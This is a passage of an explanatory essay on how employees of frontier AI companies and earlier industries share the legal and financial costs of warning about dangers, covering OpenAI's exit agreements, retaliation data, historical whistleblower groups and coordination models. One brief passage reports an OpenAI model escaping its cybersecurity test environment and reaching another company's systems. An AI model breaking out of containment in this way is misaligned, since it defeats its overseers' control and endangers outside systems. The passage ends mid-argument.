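# Collective Legal Defense and Coordinated Disclosure by Technical Employees

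## What it costs a technical employee to speak out

Collective legal defense and coordinated disclosure are ways for employees who know of a danger at work to share the burden of revealing it. They can pool lawyers or money for their legal defense, and they can agree on when and how to speak so that nobody does it alone. Insiders in tobacco, aerospace, nuclear power, transit, finance and technology have tried versions of both. Employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are the newest group to face this problem.

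The people who know most about a technical danger are usually the people who work on it. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that often only those who helped create an AI model have the information and expertise to identify its risks. If an employee's warning is right, the public benefits but the employee suffers for it. The first to speak suffers most, because no second witness can yet back their account or share the legal fees. This creates a first-mover problem, in which each person who knows of the danger waits for another to speak.

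### The kinds of cost

Legal fees are the first cost, since an employee may need a lawyer just to learn what their contract forbids. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide for AI insiders, lists $20,000 to $200,000 as a common range for legal fees in retaliation cases. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit, loss of equity or blacklisting for speaking out. Some whistleblowers pay little, because lawyers in fraud and securities cases will work for a share of what the government recovers. A warning that a lawful product is dangerous usually leads to no recovery, so a lawyer can't be paid this way.

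If the employer sues, the employee may owe damages for breach of contract or for disclosing trade secrets, and sometimes the employer's legal fees. A dismissed employee also loses income, and the loss can continue long after the dismissal if other firms in a small field will not hire them.

At technology companies, the largest cost of speaking out may be equity, the stock or similar rights that form part of an employee's pay. Employees earn equity over time, a process called vesting, and those who leave early forfeit whatever has not vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over AI safety in September 2026, left two months before any equity would have vested. Even vested equity can be impossible to sell. Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher interviewed in Roytburg's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026), has about $700,000 in shares that he cannot legally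 sell until the company has gone public and a further waiting period has ended. Ho is not a whistleblower, but his position shows how long a former employee's savings can depend on the old employer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reported that OpenAI has dropped the six months that new staff had to work before their equity began to vest. New hires who leave early now forfeit less, but they sooner hold vested equity that they may be unable to sell.

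Personal strain is the hardest consequence of speaking out to put a dollar figure on. AIWI lists mental health care, relocation, and physical or digital security among the expenses that whistleblowers may face.

### The instruments that impose them

In a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), an employee promises to keep the employer's information confidential. Most technology staff sign one when they join, and few seriously consider refusing at that point. A non-disparagement clause goes further by prohibiting criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. An equity forfeiture term lets the company cancel or take back equity if the employee breaks a condition. Mandatory arbitration sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a judge and jury, usually out of public view.

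Trade-secret law applies even to employees who have signed no agreement. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is secret and that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. An employee who wrongfully discloses one can face a civil suit or criminal charges. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity for disclosures made in confidence to a government official or an attorney, but not to a journalist, and only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

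These instruments can deter people even where they would fail in court. The Institute for Law & AI notes that judges sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower on grounds of public policy. But the employee has to decide whether to speak out before any judge rules, and the threat of a suit weighs on that decision.

### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, combined nearly all of these instruments in one set of exit papers. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online investigation, dates the company's lifelong non-disparagement terms to at least 2017. OpenAI (2024) gave people who resigned a letter and a release of claims. In the letter, the company confirmed the resignation and told anyone with vested "units", OpenAI's form of equity, to sign the release within 60 days to keep them. The release became void unless the employee signed it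 within seven days.

In return for signing, the employee kept the vested units, which is to say pay they had already earned. They agreed to the following:

- to give up all claims against the company that the law allows a person to waive, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing;
- to make no disparaging statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no end date;
- to keep proprietary information secret "at all times", under a definition that took in policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies";
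- to keep the terms of the agreement secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and to answer for any leak by those people;
- to arbitrate disputes in San Francisco, with each side paying half the cost of the arbitration and the loser generally paying the winner's lawyers.

If the employee broke the confidentiality or non-disparagement terms, OpenAI could seek damages, an injunction, its legal fees and the return of the equity. An employee could therefore lose the equity by refusing to sign, or by signing and then speaking out years later.

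The release still let signers file charges with government agencies, give them information and obey court orders. Signers had to notify the company promptly of any such order, and they gave up any money an agency might win for them. They also kept whatever rights to concerted activity (employees acting together over working conditions) US labor law does not let people sign away. The release made no general exception for telling the press or the public about a danger.

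Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign exit papers that contained a non-disparagement clause. This put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). According to *OpenAI Exodus*, an account of that year's departures, the equity was 85% of his family's net worth, and he was still bound by an NDA. Employees had signed that agreement when they joined.

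The news site Vox made the terms public in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He also said he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo contrasted that statement with leaked documents signed by Altman and other senior executives. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

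On May 23 the company retreated in a memo to former employees, described by NBC Los Angeles (2024). It said it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms and would remove them from its standard paperwork. Clauses that bound both sides were an exception, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported the release of "a majority" of past employees.

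That memo still appears to be OpenAI's latest public statement of its exit terms. Its promise covers only OpenAI's own paperwork, and it left confidentiality duties in place. Bullock and Arnold point out that the promise did not change the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose such terms, and that another frontier AI company could propose similar ones. Some statutes limit what these agreements can forbid, but those statutes do not cover every kind of warning.

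### Dangers that break no law

A protected disclosure is a report for which a statute forbids retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content, its recipient and who makes it. For AI staff, the main obstacle is mostly the content requirement. The Institute for Law & AI considers section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection because most frontier developers are based in the state. The section covers employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to the government or inside the company. The institute gives the hypothetical example of a company that releases a model after safety tests show that users can easily coax it into giving very effective help with biological weapons. The section does not protect an employee who alerts the government unless the release violates some law. The trade-secret immunity has the same gap.

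Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. It has since become less hypothetical. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They argue that an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body could not have been sure of protection.

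Some laws protect employees who report dangers that are not illegal. Illinois protects good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, and federal employees have a similar right. California's SB 53, written for frontier AI, sets a much higher threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would apply the "substantial and specific" standard to AI companies, but it was still before Congress in August 2026.

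Even a protected employee may struggle to show why the company acted against them. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports another dispute over motive, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for a "breach of trust".

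### How often retaliation follows, and what it costs

The most detailed evidence comes from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private people sue over fraud against the government and keep a share of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) starts from more than 5,000 such suits filed between 1994 and 2012 and traces up to 1,168 of the whistleblowers. The employee reported no retaliation in only 21% of cases. Employees reported being fired in more than a third of cases, harassed in about 16%, threatened in 10% and demoted in 6%.

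The later outcomes were milder than one would expect from those numbers. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, reports that whistleblowers' annual incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% ($5,500 to $6,500) lower than those of colleagues of the same gender and similar age and position at the same firm, measured one, five and ten years after the suit. Among 89 whistleblowers whose careers could be followed on a networking site, the average person found a new job within about a year, and 52% moved to one as good or better. Divorce and legal trouble were no more common among whistleblowers than among the matched colleagues. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the financial loss, while managers lost little.

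These results may not apply directly to an AI laboratory, for several reasons. The retaliation rates come from the whistleblowers' own court filings, and people who sue are probably more likely than others to have suffered harm worth suing over. The income figure is the median income of the neighborhood where the person lived, so it would not reflect a loss that did not make them move. People with public career profiles may have done better than those without. These whistleblowers could also expect about $140,000 on average in rewards, while someone who warns of a lawful danger generally cannot expect any.

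Surveys of ordinary employees give lower and less consistent rates. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a research group, found that 46% of people who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation, a figure that Jaeger notes was the same in 2020 and 2023. The data in ECI's *The State of Speak-Up Culture* (2023) are the median across 42 countries, so they don't describe any one country's workforce. For the United States, ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) gave a rate of 44%, double the 22% of 2013. EY's *Global Integrity Report* found that 16% of employees had faced retaliation or seen someone else face it, compared with four in ten board members.

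The surveys also disagree about how many employees stay silent. ECI (2023) found that 72% of employees who observed misconduct reported it. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), with 1.2 million responses from staff at 98 companies, put the share at half. Of those in the Ethisphere data who said they would not report, 59% cited fear of retaliation, according to the employment law firm Outten & Golden. All these surveys rely on self-reports and cover misconduct in general. Measuring what happens to AI researchers who take a safety warning outside the company would require a different sample.

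### A simple ledger

A formula can show how the costs combine:

Expected cost = F + q × r × (J + E + D)

The values below are illustrative. E is based on Kokotajlo's case, F is at the bottom of AIWI's range, and r is close to the ECI rate. The other values are assumptions.

| Term | Meaning | Value | Mechanisms that aim at it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | Fees the employee pays in any case | $20,000 | Shared lawyers, legal defense funds |
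| q | Chance that the company identifies the employee | 0.5 | Information escrows, conditional letters |
| r | Chance of retaliation once it does | 0.5 | Joint disclosure, whistleblower statutes, labor law and unions |
| J | Lost income | $300,000 | Mutual-aid funds, union contracts |
| E | Lost equity | $2 million | Negotiated releases, limits on forfeiture terms |
| D | Damages and defense costs | $150,000 | Legal defense funds, indemnities, subpoenas, laws that limit NDAs |

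A joint disclosure is one that two or more insiders plan and make together. An information escrow is an intermediary that keeps reports sealed until a stated condition is met, usually that enough matching reports have arrived. The signatures on a conditional letter are published together, and only if enough people sign. Legal defense funds pay legal costs, while mutual-aid funds cover living costs or lost pay. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's legal costs or damages.

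The three losses total $2.45 million. The chance of suffering them is 0.5 × 0.5, or one in four, so the expected loss is $612,500. With the fees, the expected cost is $632,500.

Most of the total is equity (E), and without it the total falls to $132,500. A defense fund that paid all of F and D would save this employee only $57,500, about 9% of the total. For a colleague with no equity at stake, the same fund would cover 43%. The total is also sensitive to r. It is $216,000 at EY's 16% and about $988,000 at the 79% implied by the False Claims Act cases.

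On these numbers, the employee has a 75% chance of losing $20,000 and a 25% chance of losing $2.47 million. Someone with most of their family's savings at stake may reasonably care more about the larger loss than about the average. The formula also leaves out personal strain and assumes that the losses arrive together, after retaliation. Under OpenAI's exit terms, the threat to equity came sooner, because anyone who refused to sign faced it, whether or not they had spoken publicly.

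The first-mover problem arises when r depends on how many people speak. Suppose that ten employees know of a danger and each would accept an expected cost of up to $200,000. Each would face $632,500 by speaking alone, so all ten stay silent. If they all spoke at once and r fell to 0.1, each would face $142,500 and be willing to speak, but no employee can bring the cost down to that level by going first.

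## Disclosing as a group

The example of the ten silent employees assumes that r, the chance of retaliation, falls when people speak together, and there are good reasons to expect this. An employer will find it harder to dismiss matching accounts from several people as a mistake or a grudge than one critic's account, especially if those people work in different departments and saw the problem separately. Firing several specialists also costs a company more than firing one, and reporters and legislators are more likely to notice. If the group has no obvious leader, the employer has nobody to single out.

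But members of a group that publishes its names can't stay anonymous. The expected cost of $142,500 in that example is based on a one-half chance, q, that the company identifies the employee. Signing openly raises q to 1. If the chance of retaliation, r, stays at 0.1, the expected cost rises to $265,000 each, more than the $200,000 that each employee would accept. The chance of retaliation would have to fall to about 7% before all ten would sign.

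Most of the evidence on what happens to groups comes from famous cases. None of them includes a colleague who gave the same warning alone, so they can't isolate the effect of disclosing as a group. They do show how employers treated the groups and who helped them.

### BART: dismissed together

In the early 1970s, three engineers at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a commuter railway then under construction around San Francisco, lost confidence in its automated train control. In *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Unger reconstructs the case from more than 40 documents. Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, sent his superiors five memos, the earliest in April 1969. He predicted that once the system was fully operating, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, wrote similar memos, and his superiors warned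 him not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, objected to how BART and its contractors supervised installation and testing.

Late in 1971 the three engineers went in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Helix circulated a report to the other directors and then told the press about the dispute. According to Friedlander's *Case three engineers vs BART*, Hjortsvang had thought publicity was the worst thing that could happen to their proposals. When the board met in February 1972, a consultant presented the criticisms and the engineers stayed anonymous, so the directors did not hear the problems directly from employees in two departments. The board backed management by a large majority.

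Managers then identified the engineers and told them in early March to resign or be fired. All three refused to resign, and BART dismissed them without written reasons.

The California Society of Professional Engineers was the first to help them. Bruder had phoned its president just before the board meeting. The society investigated, concluded that the three had acted in the public interest, and sent a report to the state senate in June. The state legislature's own inquiry confirmed mismanagement but did not mention the engineers. On October 2, three weeks after BART opened, a train overran the station at Fremont, injuring several passengers. A short circuit had made it speed up when it should have slowed down. Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* recounts that by the end of the year the society was no longer active in the case, apparently because of pressure from members who worked for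 the firms running the project.

The engineers sued for $885,000. Blankenzee also accused BART officials of discouraging other employers from hiring him. In January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, filed an amicus brief, a legal argument submitted by someone who is not a party to the lawsuit. The IEEE took no position on the facts but urged the court to rule that every engineer's employment contract includes an implied duty to protect public safety, so that firing an engineer for honoring that duty would breach the contract.

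Shortly afterward BART offered to settle, reportedly for $75,000, or about 8% of the claim. An even split would have given each engineer $25,000 before legal costs. The engineers accepted because they were short of money and unsure of winning. They had also damaged their case by falsely denying to management that they had prompted Helix to act. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the IEEE's argument.

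Acting as a group of three did not save the engineers' jobs. It may have made the case more attractive to professional societies, but the IEEE filed its brief almost three years after the dismissals. The engineers needed one to two years to rebuild their careers. In 1978 the IEEE set up a procedure for members to ask for help if they faced retaliation for ethical conduct, and one of its societies gave the three engineers an award and $750 each.

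### General Electric: resigning first

On February 2, 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, three managers in General Electric's nuclear division, resigned together and called in the press. GE could no longer fire them, but they gave up their salaries immediately. Minor had three children and no prospect of another job in the industry, and he was prepared to become an electrician, his son told Guernica.

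Bridenbaugh had the most specific warning. He was responsible for the safety of the Mark I containment, the structure around a reactor meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. He explained in ABC News' *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011) that its designers had not allowed for the sudden forces that a loss of coolant could create, and that those forces could tear it apart. Minor was shaken by a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which began when a worker used a candle to search for leaks. Minor's (1976) resignation letter went much further, condemning nuclear waste, plutonium fuel and the spread of nuclear weapons.

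According to Nader's *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, John Pastore, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and had long championed nuclear power, soon invited the three to testify, along with an engineer who had just left the federal nuclear regulator. The committee held hearings from February 18 to March 4, and its published record, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), fills nearly 1,800 pages.

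Critics questioned the group's motives. Time's *The San Jose Three* reported that all three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a California group whose classes had discussed nuclear hazards, and that some scientists thought the timing was political. The engineers had made their decision in December and then, according to Time, planned the announcement with another foundation member, who also ran a campaign for a ballot measure to restrict new reactors.

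A GE spokesman said that the men had never told management of "any broad concern" about nuclear power. *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Bridenbaugh by the allied antinuclear group Committee to Bridge the Gap, says that he had tried to get GE, the regulator and plant operators to fix the containment before he resigned. Both accounts could be accurate, since he could have complained about the containment without raising a broad concern about nuclear power.

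The containment warning proved well founded. GE later strengthened Mark I structures to withstand these forces. Bridenbaugh believed the changes had dealt with the flaws he identified, although he still thought the design was somewhat more vulnerable than others. It is hard to tell whether the resignations hastened those changes.

The three also partly solved their income problem together by founding a consulting firm, MHB, after activists, legislators and foreign governments began asking Minor for advice. This option depended on having skills that were useful outside their old company.

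### Morton Thiokol: protection from a customer

On the night before the Challenger launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the solid rocket boosters for NASA's space shuttle, argued that the cold made launching unsafe. Executives overruled them, and all seven crew members died. Axios' *Unheard whistles* (2026) identifies five engineers who led the call for a delay, including Roger Boisjoly, Arnie Thompson and Allan McDonald. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who approved the launch did not know that the engineers still opposed it.

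The engineers had not planned a joint disclosure. The commission called them as witnesses, and company lawyers told them to answer yes or no and volunteer nothing. Boisjoly wrote in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment* that he, Thompson and McDonald ignored this advice. He later handed a commission member his memos. The company could use employees who had stayed silent during the launch debate as evidence against those who spoke. When the general manager testified that the engineers had been divided, Boisjoly replied that most of the others had not spoken during the debate, and that a manager had since interpreted remarks by some of them as support for the launch.

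Thiokol then moved McDonald and Boisjoly to jobs that kept them away from NASA. They told the commission about the moves on May 2. Its chairman, William Rogers, called the suggestion of retaliation "shocking", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. The company replied that it had changed duties but had not demoted anyone.

Within weeks, more than 30 Democratic senators signed a letter of protest and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*. Thiokol's chairman had told a newspaper that employees were not paid "to wander around the country gossiping with people". Representative Edward Markey proposed a resolution to bar the company from NASA contracts until someone had determined how it was treating the whistleblowers. The Congressional Record index entry *Morton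 Thiokol, Inc* (1986) lists the resolution and remarks on it from May 14 and May 20.

Accounts of the result differ. According to KPBS (2021), the company relented, promoted McDonald to vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints that had failed. He stayed until 2001. Boisjoly wrote that McDonald got his old job back, without a promotion or control of the redesign, while some who had kept silent were promoted. Boisjoly was writing before 1989, so a later promotion might explain part of the difference.

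Boisjoly did much worse. Some colleagues believed that the testimony was harming the company, and he found the workplace so hostile that he stopped going in July 1986. After six months of sick leave, he qualified for disability payments of 60% of his salary, which were due to end after two years. The senators could press Thiokol to restore his contact with NASA, but they could not repair his relations with his colleagues.

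Thiokol depended on NASA for contracts, so Congress could punish the company quickly. The BART engineers had no comparable customer to turn to. This difference probably mattered more than the size of either group.

### Groups in the technology industry

Most technology workers who have signed group warnings by name had left the companies they criticized. The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 had 13 signers, seven named and six anonymous, according to the text published by VentureBeat. Six of the seven named signers were former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, as were two who had left.

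The signers called on AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization;
- to let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
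- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers accepted that employees should use an anonymous internal and regulatory process first, once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public. Three well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Their support gave it credibility that the anonymous signatures could not, but none of them could confirm what was happening inside OpenAI.

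The letter made general complaints about the companies and revealed no specific hazard. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticized the lack of detail and noted that confidentiality agreements might explain it. In press coverage that day, Daniel Kokotajlo, an organizer, made only one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Signing as a group could show that several insiders were worried, but it did not free any of them to share the evidence.

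In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to submit an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the motion for them. Less than two weeks later, nine former employees joined more than 20 other people in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that five of the nine had also joined the brief.

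The letter concerned OpenAI's plan to restructure so that its nonprofit would no longer control the business. The signers asked the two officials to halt the plan, demand transparency and keep the nonprofit in control. The group could contribute memories of what OpenAI's leaders had told staff, which individual experts outside the company could not. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, told NBC DFW that leadership had "repeatedly emphasized" a primary duty to humanity. Several people who were present could support or contradict such a claim without producing a confidential document.

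In September 2025, a smaller group of current and former Meta employees, represented by the legal nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, took documents to Congress. They alleged that the company had suppressed research on harm to children in its virtual-reality products. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified at a Senate hearing, while the current employees stayed out of public view. Meta denied the allegations. The documents came from several people and gave senators more to check than the general complaints of the "Right to Warn" signers.

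A company can't dismiss former employees, but it may still sue them and, if it is private, may still control when they can sell their shares. Former employees also know only what happened before they left, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly because new models appear every few months. Current employees can describe the next release, but they have the most to lose by doing so.

### Why colleagues may not join

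Even colleagues who believe a warning may refuse to support it. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models this problem in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). In the model, a whistleblower reports a problem, and each colleague privately judges how serious it is, then decides separately whether to support the report. Management upholds the report only if a large enough share of colleagues support it.

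A supporting witness has to give evidence, which exposes the witness's own conduct in a way that staying silent does not. A nurse who confirms that a ward was unsafe, for example, may have to explain why she kept working there without objecting. An engineer who confirms that a safety test was inadequate may have signed off on it. The exposure is worst when the problem is systemic, because almost everyone took some part in it.

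Ercole derives the severity above which colleagues will support a report. In simplified notation:

Minimum severity = [k + H + s/(1 − s) × D] / B

Here k is the direct burden of supporting the report, such as time, H is the expected harm from exposing one's own conduct, and s is the share of colleagues whose support management requires. D is how much better off a colleague is by staying silent if management rejects the report, and B is the credit, per unit of severity, for backing a report that management upholds.

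Suppose B = 1, k = 1, H = 4, D = 3 and management requires half of the colleagues to join (s = 0.5). The minimum severity is then 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. If management requires three quarters of them, the minimum rises to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, because each colleague is less confident that enough others will join. If supporters have immunity for their own conduct, H becomes 0 and the minimum in the first case falls from 8 to 4. These numbers are invented, and only the comparisons matter.

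The formula does not include the whistleblower's punishment, so in this model a law that protects the person who reports can produce more reports without making colleagues more willing to support that person. Ercole proposes an amnesty for supporting colleagues, modeled on the immunity that competition law can give the first member of a price-fixing cartel to cooperate. An amnesty would also make it easier for colleagues to organize openly. If enough of them commit to testify together, none has to guess how many others will, but without an amnesty each would still have to answer for their own past conduct.

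Some colleagues go further and build a case against the whistleblower by filing complaints or giving negative testimony. Starting such a case is relatively safe because a complaint doesn't reveal what its author privately believes about the original report, whereas early support does. Ercole argues that opposition therefore spreads through a workplace more easily than support.

Ercole did not estimate the model's values from hospital data, so the model offers a possible explanation for the NHS's failures but does not measure how much of them it explains. It also fits some engineering cases only loosely. Boisjoly's colleagues resented him because they thought he was harming the company, which is a different motive from fear of exposing themselves. Management may also reject a warning that has plenty of support. At the Countess of Chester Hospital, several consultants raised the alarm about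 deaths among newborns, and executives made them apologize in writing to the nurse they had reported.

### Does a larger number of witnesses help?

An extra witness to a danger could report it, but also gives the other witnesses one more person to wait for. Economists study this with a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Each of n people receives a benefit b if at least one of them reports, and anyone who reports loses c, which is smaller than b. A lone witness will always report. In a larger group, each person would rather someone else did it.

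If all of them reason alike, each settles on a chance of staying silent at which reporting and waiting are equally attractive. Reporting yields b − c for certain. Waiting yields b unless the other n − 1 people all stay silent. The two are equal when the chance that all the others stay silent is c/b. Each person's chance of silence is therefore (c/b) raised to the power 1/(n − 1). With a cost equal to one fifth of the benefit, the theory gives these results:

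| People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance that nobody reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested this prediction with groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteers at all, the opposite of the prediction. People's choices were more random than the theory assumes, and a larger group had more people who might step forward.

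An older experiment, however, suggests that people can be less likely to report a physical danger when they are in a group. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students to fill in questionnaires and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it. When three sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of groups. If each of the three had acted like a student sitting alone, the figure would have been about 98%. The students seem to have taken one another's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong, and experts looking at an ambiguous test result could make the same mistake.

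No participant in either experiment risked a job, and reporting did not become safer when others joined in. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people who wait for one another than about a group that has agreed to act.

### How group disclosure fails

An employer can dismiss a whole group if the group is small enough to replace. BART did this, SpaceX fired several employees over an open letter in 2022, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers together in October 2026. A large group protects its participants more than its organizers. Thousands of Google employees joined a walkout in 2018, and two of its organizers later said the company had retaliated against them.

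Members of a group also share one another's weaknesses. The false denials weakened the position of all three BART engineers in settlement talks. At GE, the engineers' ties to one organization made it easier to portray three resignations as a campaign. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when its spokesperson said that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, a competitor. The organizers answered that none of the letter's signers from OpenAI worked there. Hinton, who also signed, stressed that the letter had no connection to Musk's lawsuit. A group can prepare for such attacks by disclosing its funding and its members' affiliations before the employer does.

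Coordination can also make separate accounts look rehearsed. Witnesses who write down what they saw before discussing it can later show that they did not copy one another. But an employer can use notes, drafts and messages to identify the group's members, and in a lawsuit a court may order the members to hand over these records. The employer can find the records even more easily if members use the company's own devices or chat system.

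Recruitment is the most dangerous stage, because the organizer has to reveal the plan to people who may refuse to join. A larger group would make speaking safer, but approaching more people makes the plan harder to keep secret. If each person approached has a 10% chance of exposing it, by accident or on purpose, the plan has a 27% chance of coming out when the organizer approaches three people and a 65% chance when the organizer approaches ten.

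## Holding names back until enough people have joined

An organizer who doesn't want to approach colleagues one by one can ask them to go separately to an intermediary. Each person hands over a report or a signature, and the intermediary keeps it sealed until enough others have done the same. Until then, people who decide against joining can't find out who has joined. If too few come forward, the employer shouldn't learn any names.

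An information escrow collects separate reports in this way, while a conditional letter collects signatures to a single text. Both keep people from ending up in a group too small to protect them, but neither makes the final group safer than an open letter with the same names would. In the earlier example of ten employees, sealing the names until all ten had signed would still leave each of them with an expected cost of $265,000, which is more than they would accept. The publication threshold has to be high enough to make retaliation unlikely but low enough for the group to reach.

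### Sealed reports

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes an escrow designed mainly for sexual harassment complaints at universities. A student deposits a written complaint about a professor. The escrow agent keeps it sealed until another student deposits a complaint about the same professor, then forwards both to the authorities. When students deposit their complaints, they don't know whether theirs is the first or the one that triggers the release.

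Holding names back addresses two reasons for not wanting to go first. A lone accuser is easier to discredit, and may also doubt that what happened was really wrong. A second sealed report helps with both problems. It is also better evidence than a complaint from someone who had already heard about the first, because neither author could have copied the other. People can also deposit a report soon after the event, which preserves details they might later forget.

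Ayres and Unkovic preferred that the agent forward matching reports automatically instead of introducing the depositors to each other, since people might otherwise file false reports to find out who else had complained. Under their rules, depositors could turn a sealed report into an ordinary complaint at any time but could not withdraw it for a year or two. Without that waiting period, someone could make a deposit, see whether it triggered a release, and take it back if nothing happened.

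The main drawback is that many reports are never matched. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where 10% of victims would complain on their own. They assumed the escrow would attract 15% of the victims who would otherwise stay silent and 5% of those who would otherwise complain directly. With a threshold of two, the chance that a harassing professor faced an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%, but nearly three quarters of the deposited reports were never unsealed. With a threshold of three, 97% were never unsealed.

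These inputs came from informal conversations with professors and students, so the outputs are only illustrations, but they show two ways an escrow can backfire. If 70% of victims would complain without an escrow, adding one slightly lowers the chance of an investigation, from 94.6% to 93.8%, because it diverts more complaints than it attracts. A professor who harasses only one student is also safer with an escrow, because that student's deposit can never match another.

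An escrow suits a danger that several people know about but few would report alone. If only one engineer knows, or if somebody was about to call a regulator, the escrow may keep the warning from getting out or delay it, and delay is a serious problem when a product is about to launch. Ayres and Unkovic also worried that investigators who got used to matching complaints would take single ones less seriously, which would hurt people with no colleague to match with.

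### Letters that publish only if enough people sign

Signers of a conditional letter agree on the wording in advance and go public under their own names. Matthew Cashman of MIT calls this arrangement a social assurance contract. One of his examples is a university letter that stays private until 200 faculty members have signed. If it doesn't reach 200, the holder destroys the letter and the signatures.

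*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) compares withholding names until enough people have signed with an open letter, which names its signers however few there are. In the model, a committed group signs in either case and everyone else is undecided. Being named harms a signer less as the published group grows. Undecided people weigh that harm against the value they place on having their name on the statement.

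Each undecided person has a slightly different impression of how favorable conditions are. When those differences are very small, someone on the verge of joining should treat every level of turnout among the undecided as equally likely. That makes it possible to calculate how large the benefit must be for them to join.

In Cashman's example, the pool of possible signers has size 1, the committed group makes up 0.2 of it, and the exposure cost is 1 minus the size of the published group. An open letter could attract anything from 0.2 to 1 of the pool, so its exposure cost would lie between 0.8 and 0, with an average of 0.40. An undecided person signs only if speaking is worth at least 0.40 to them.

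Now suppose that the letter appears only if the group reaches 0.7, and that signing costs 0.06 in time and effort.

- Turnout has to carry the group from 0.2 to at least 0.7. Successful outcomes cover 0.3 of a range of 0.8, so the chance of publication is 37.5%.
- A published group has between 0.7 and 1 of the pool, so the exposure cost averages 0.15.
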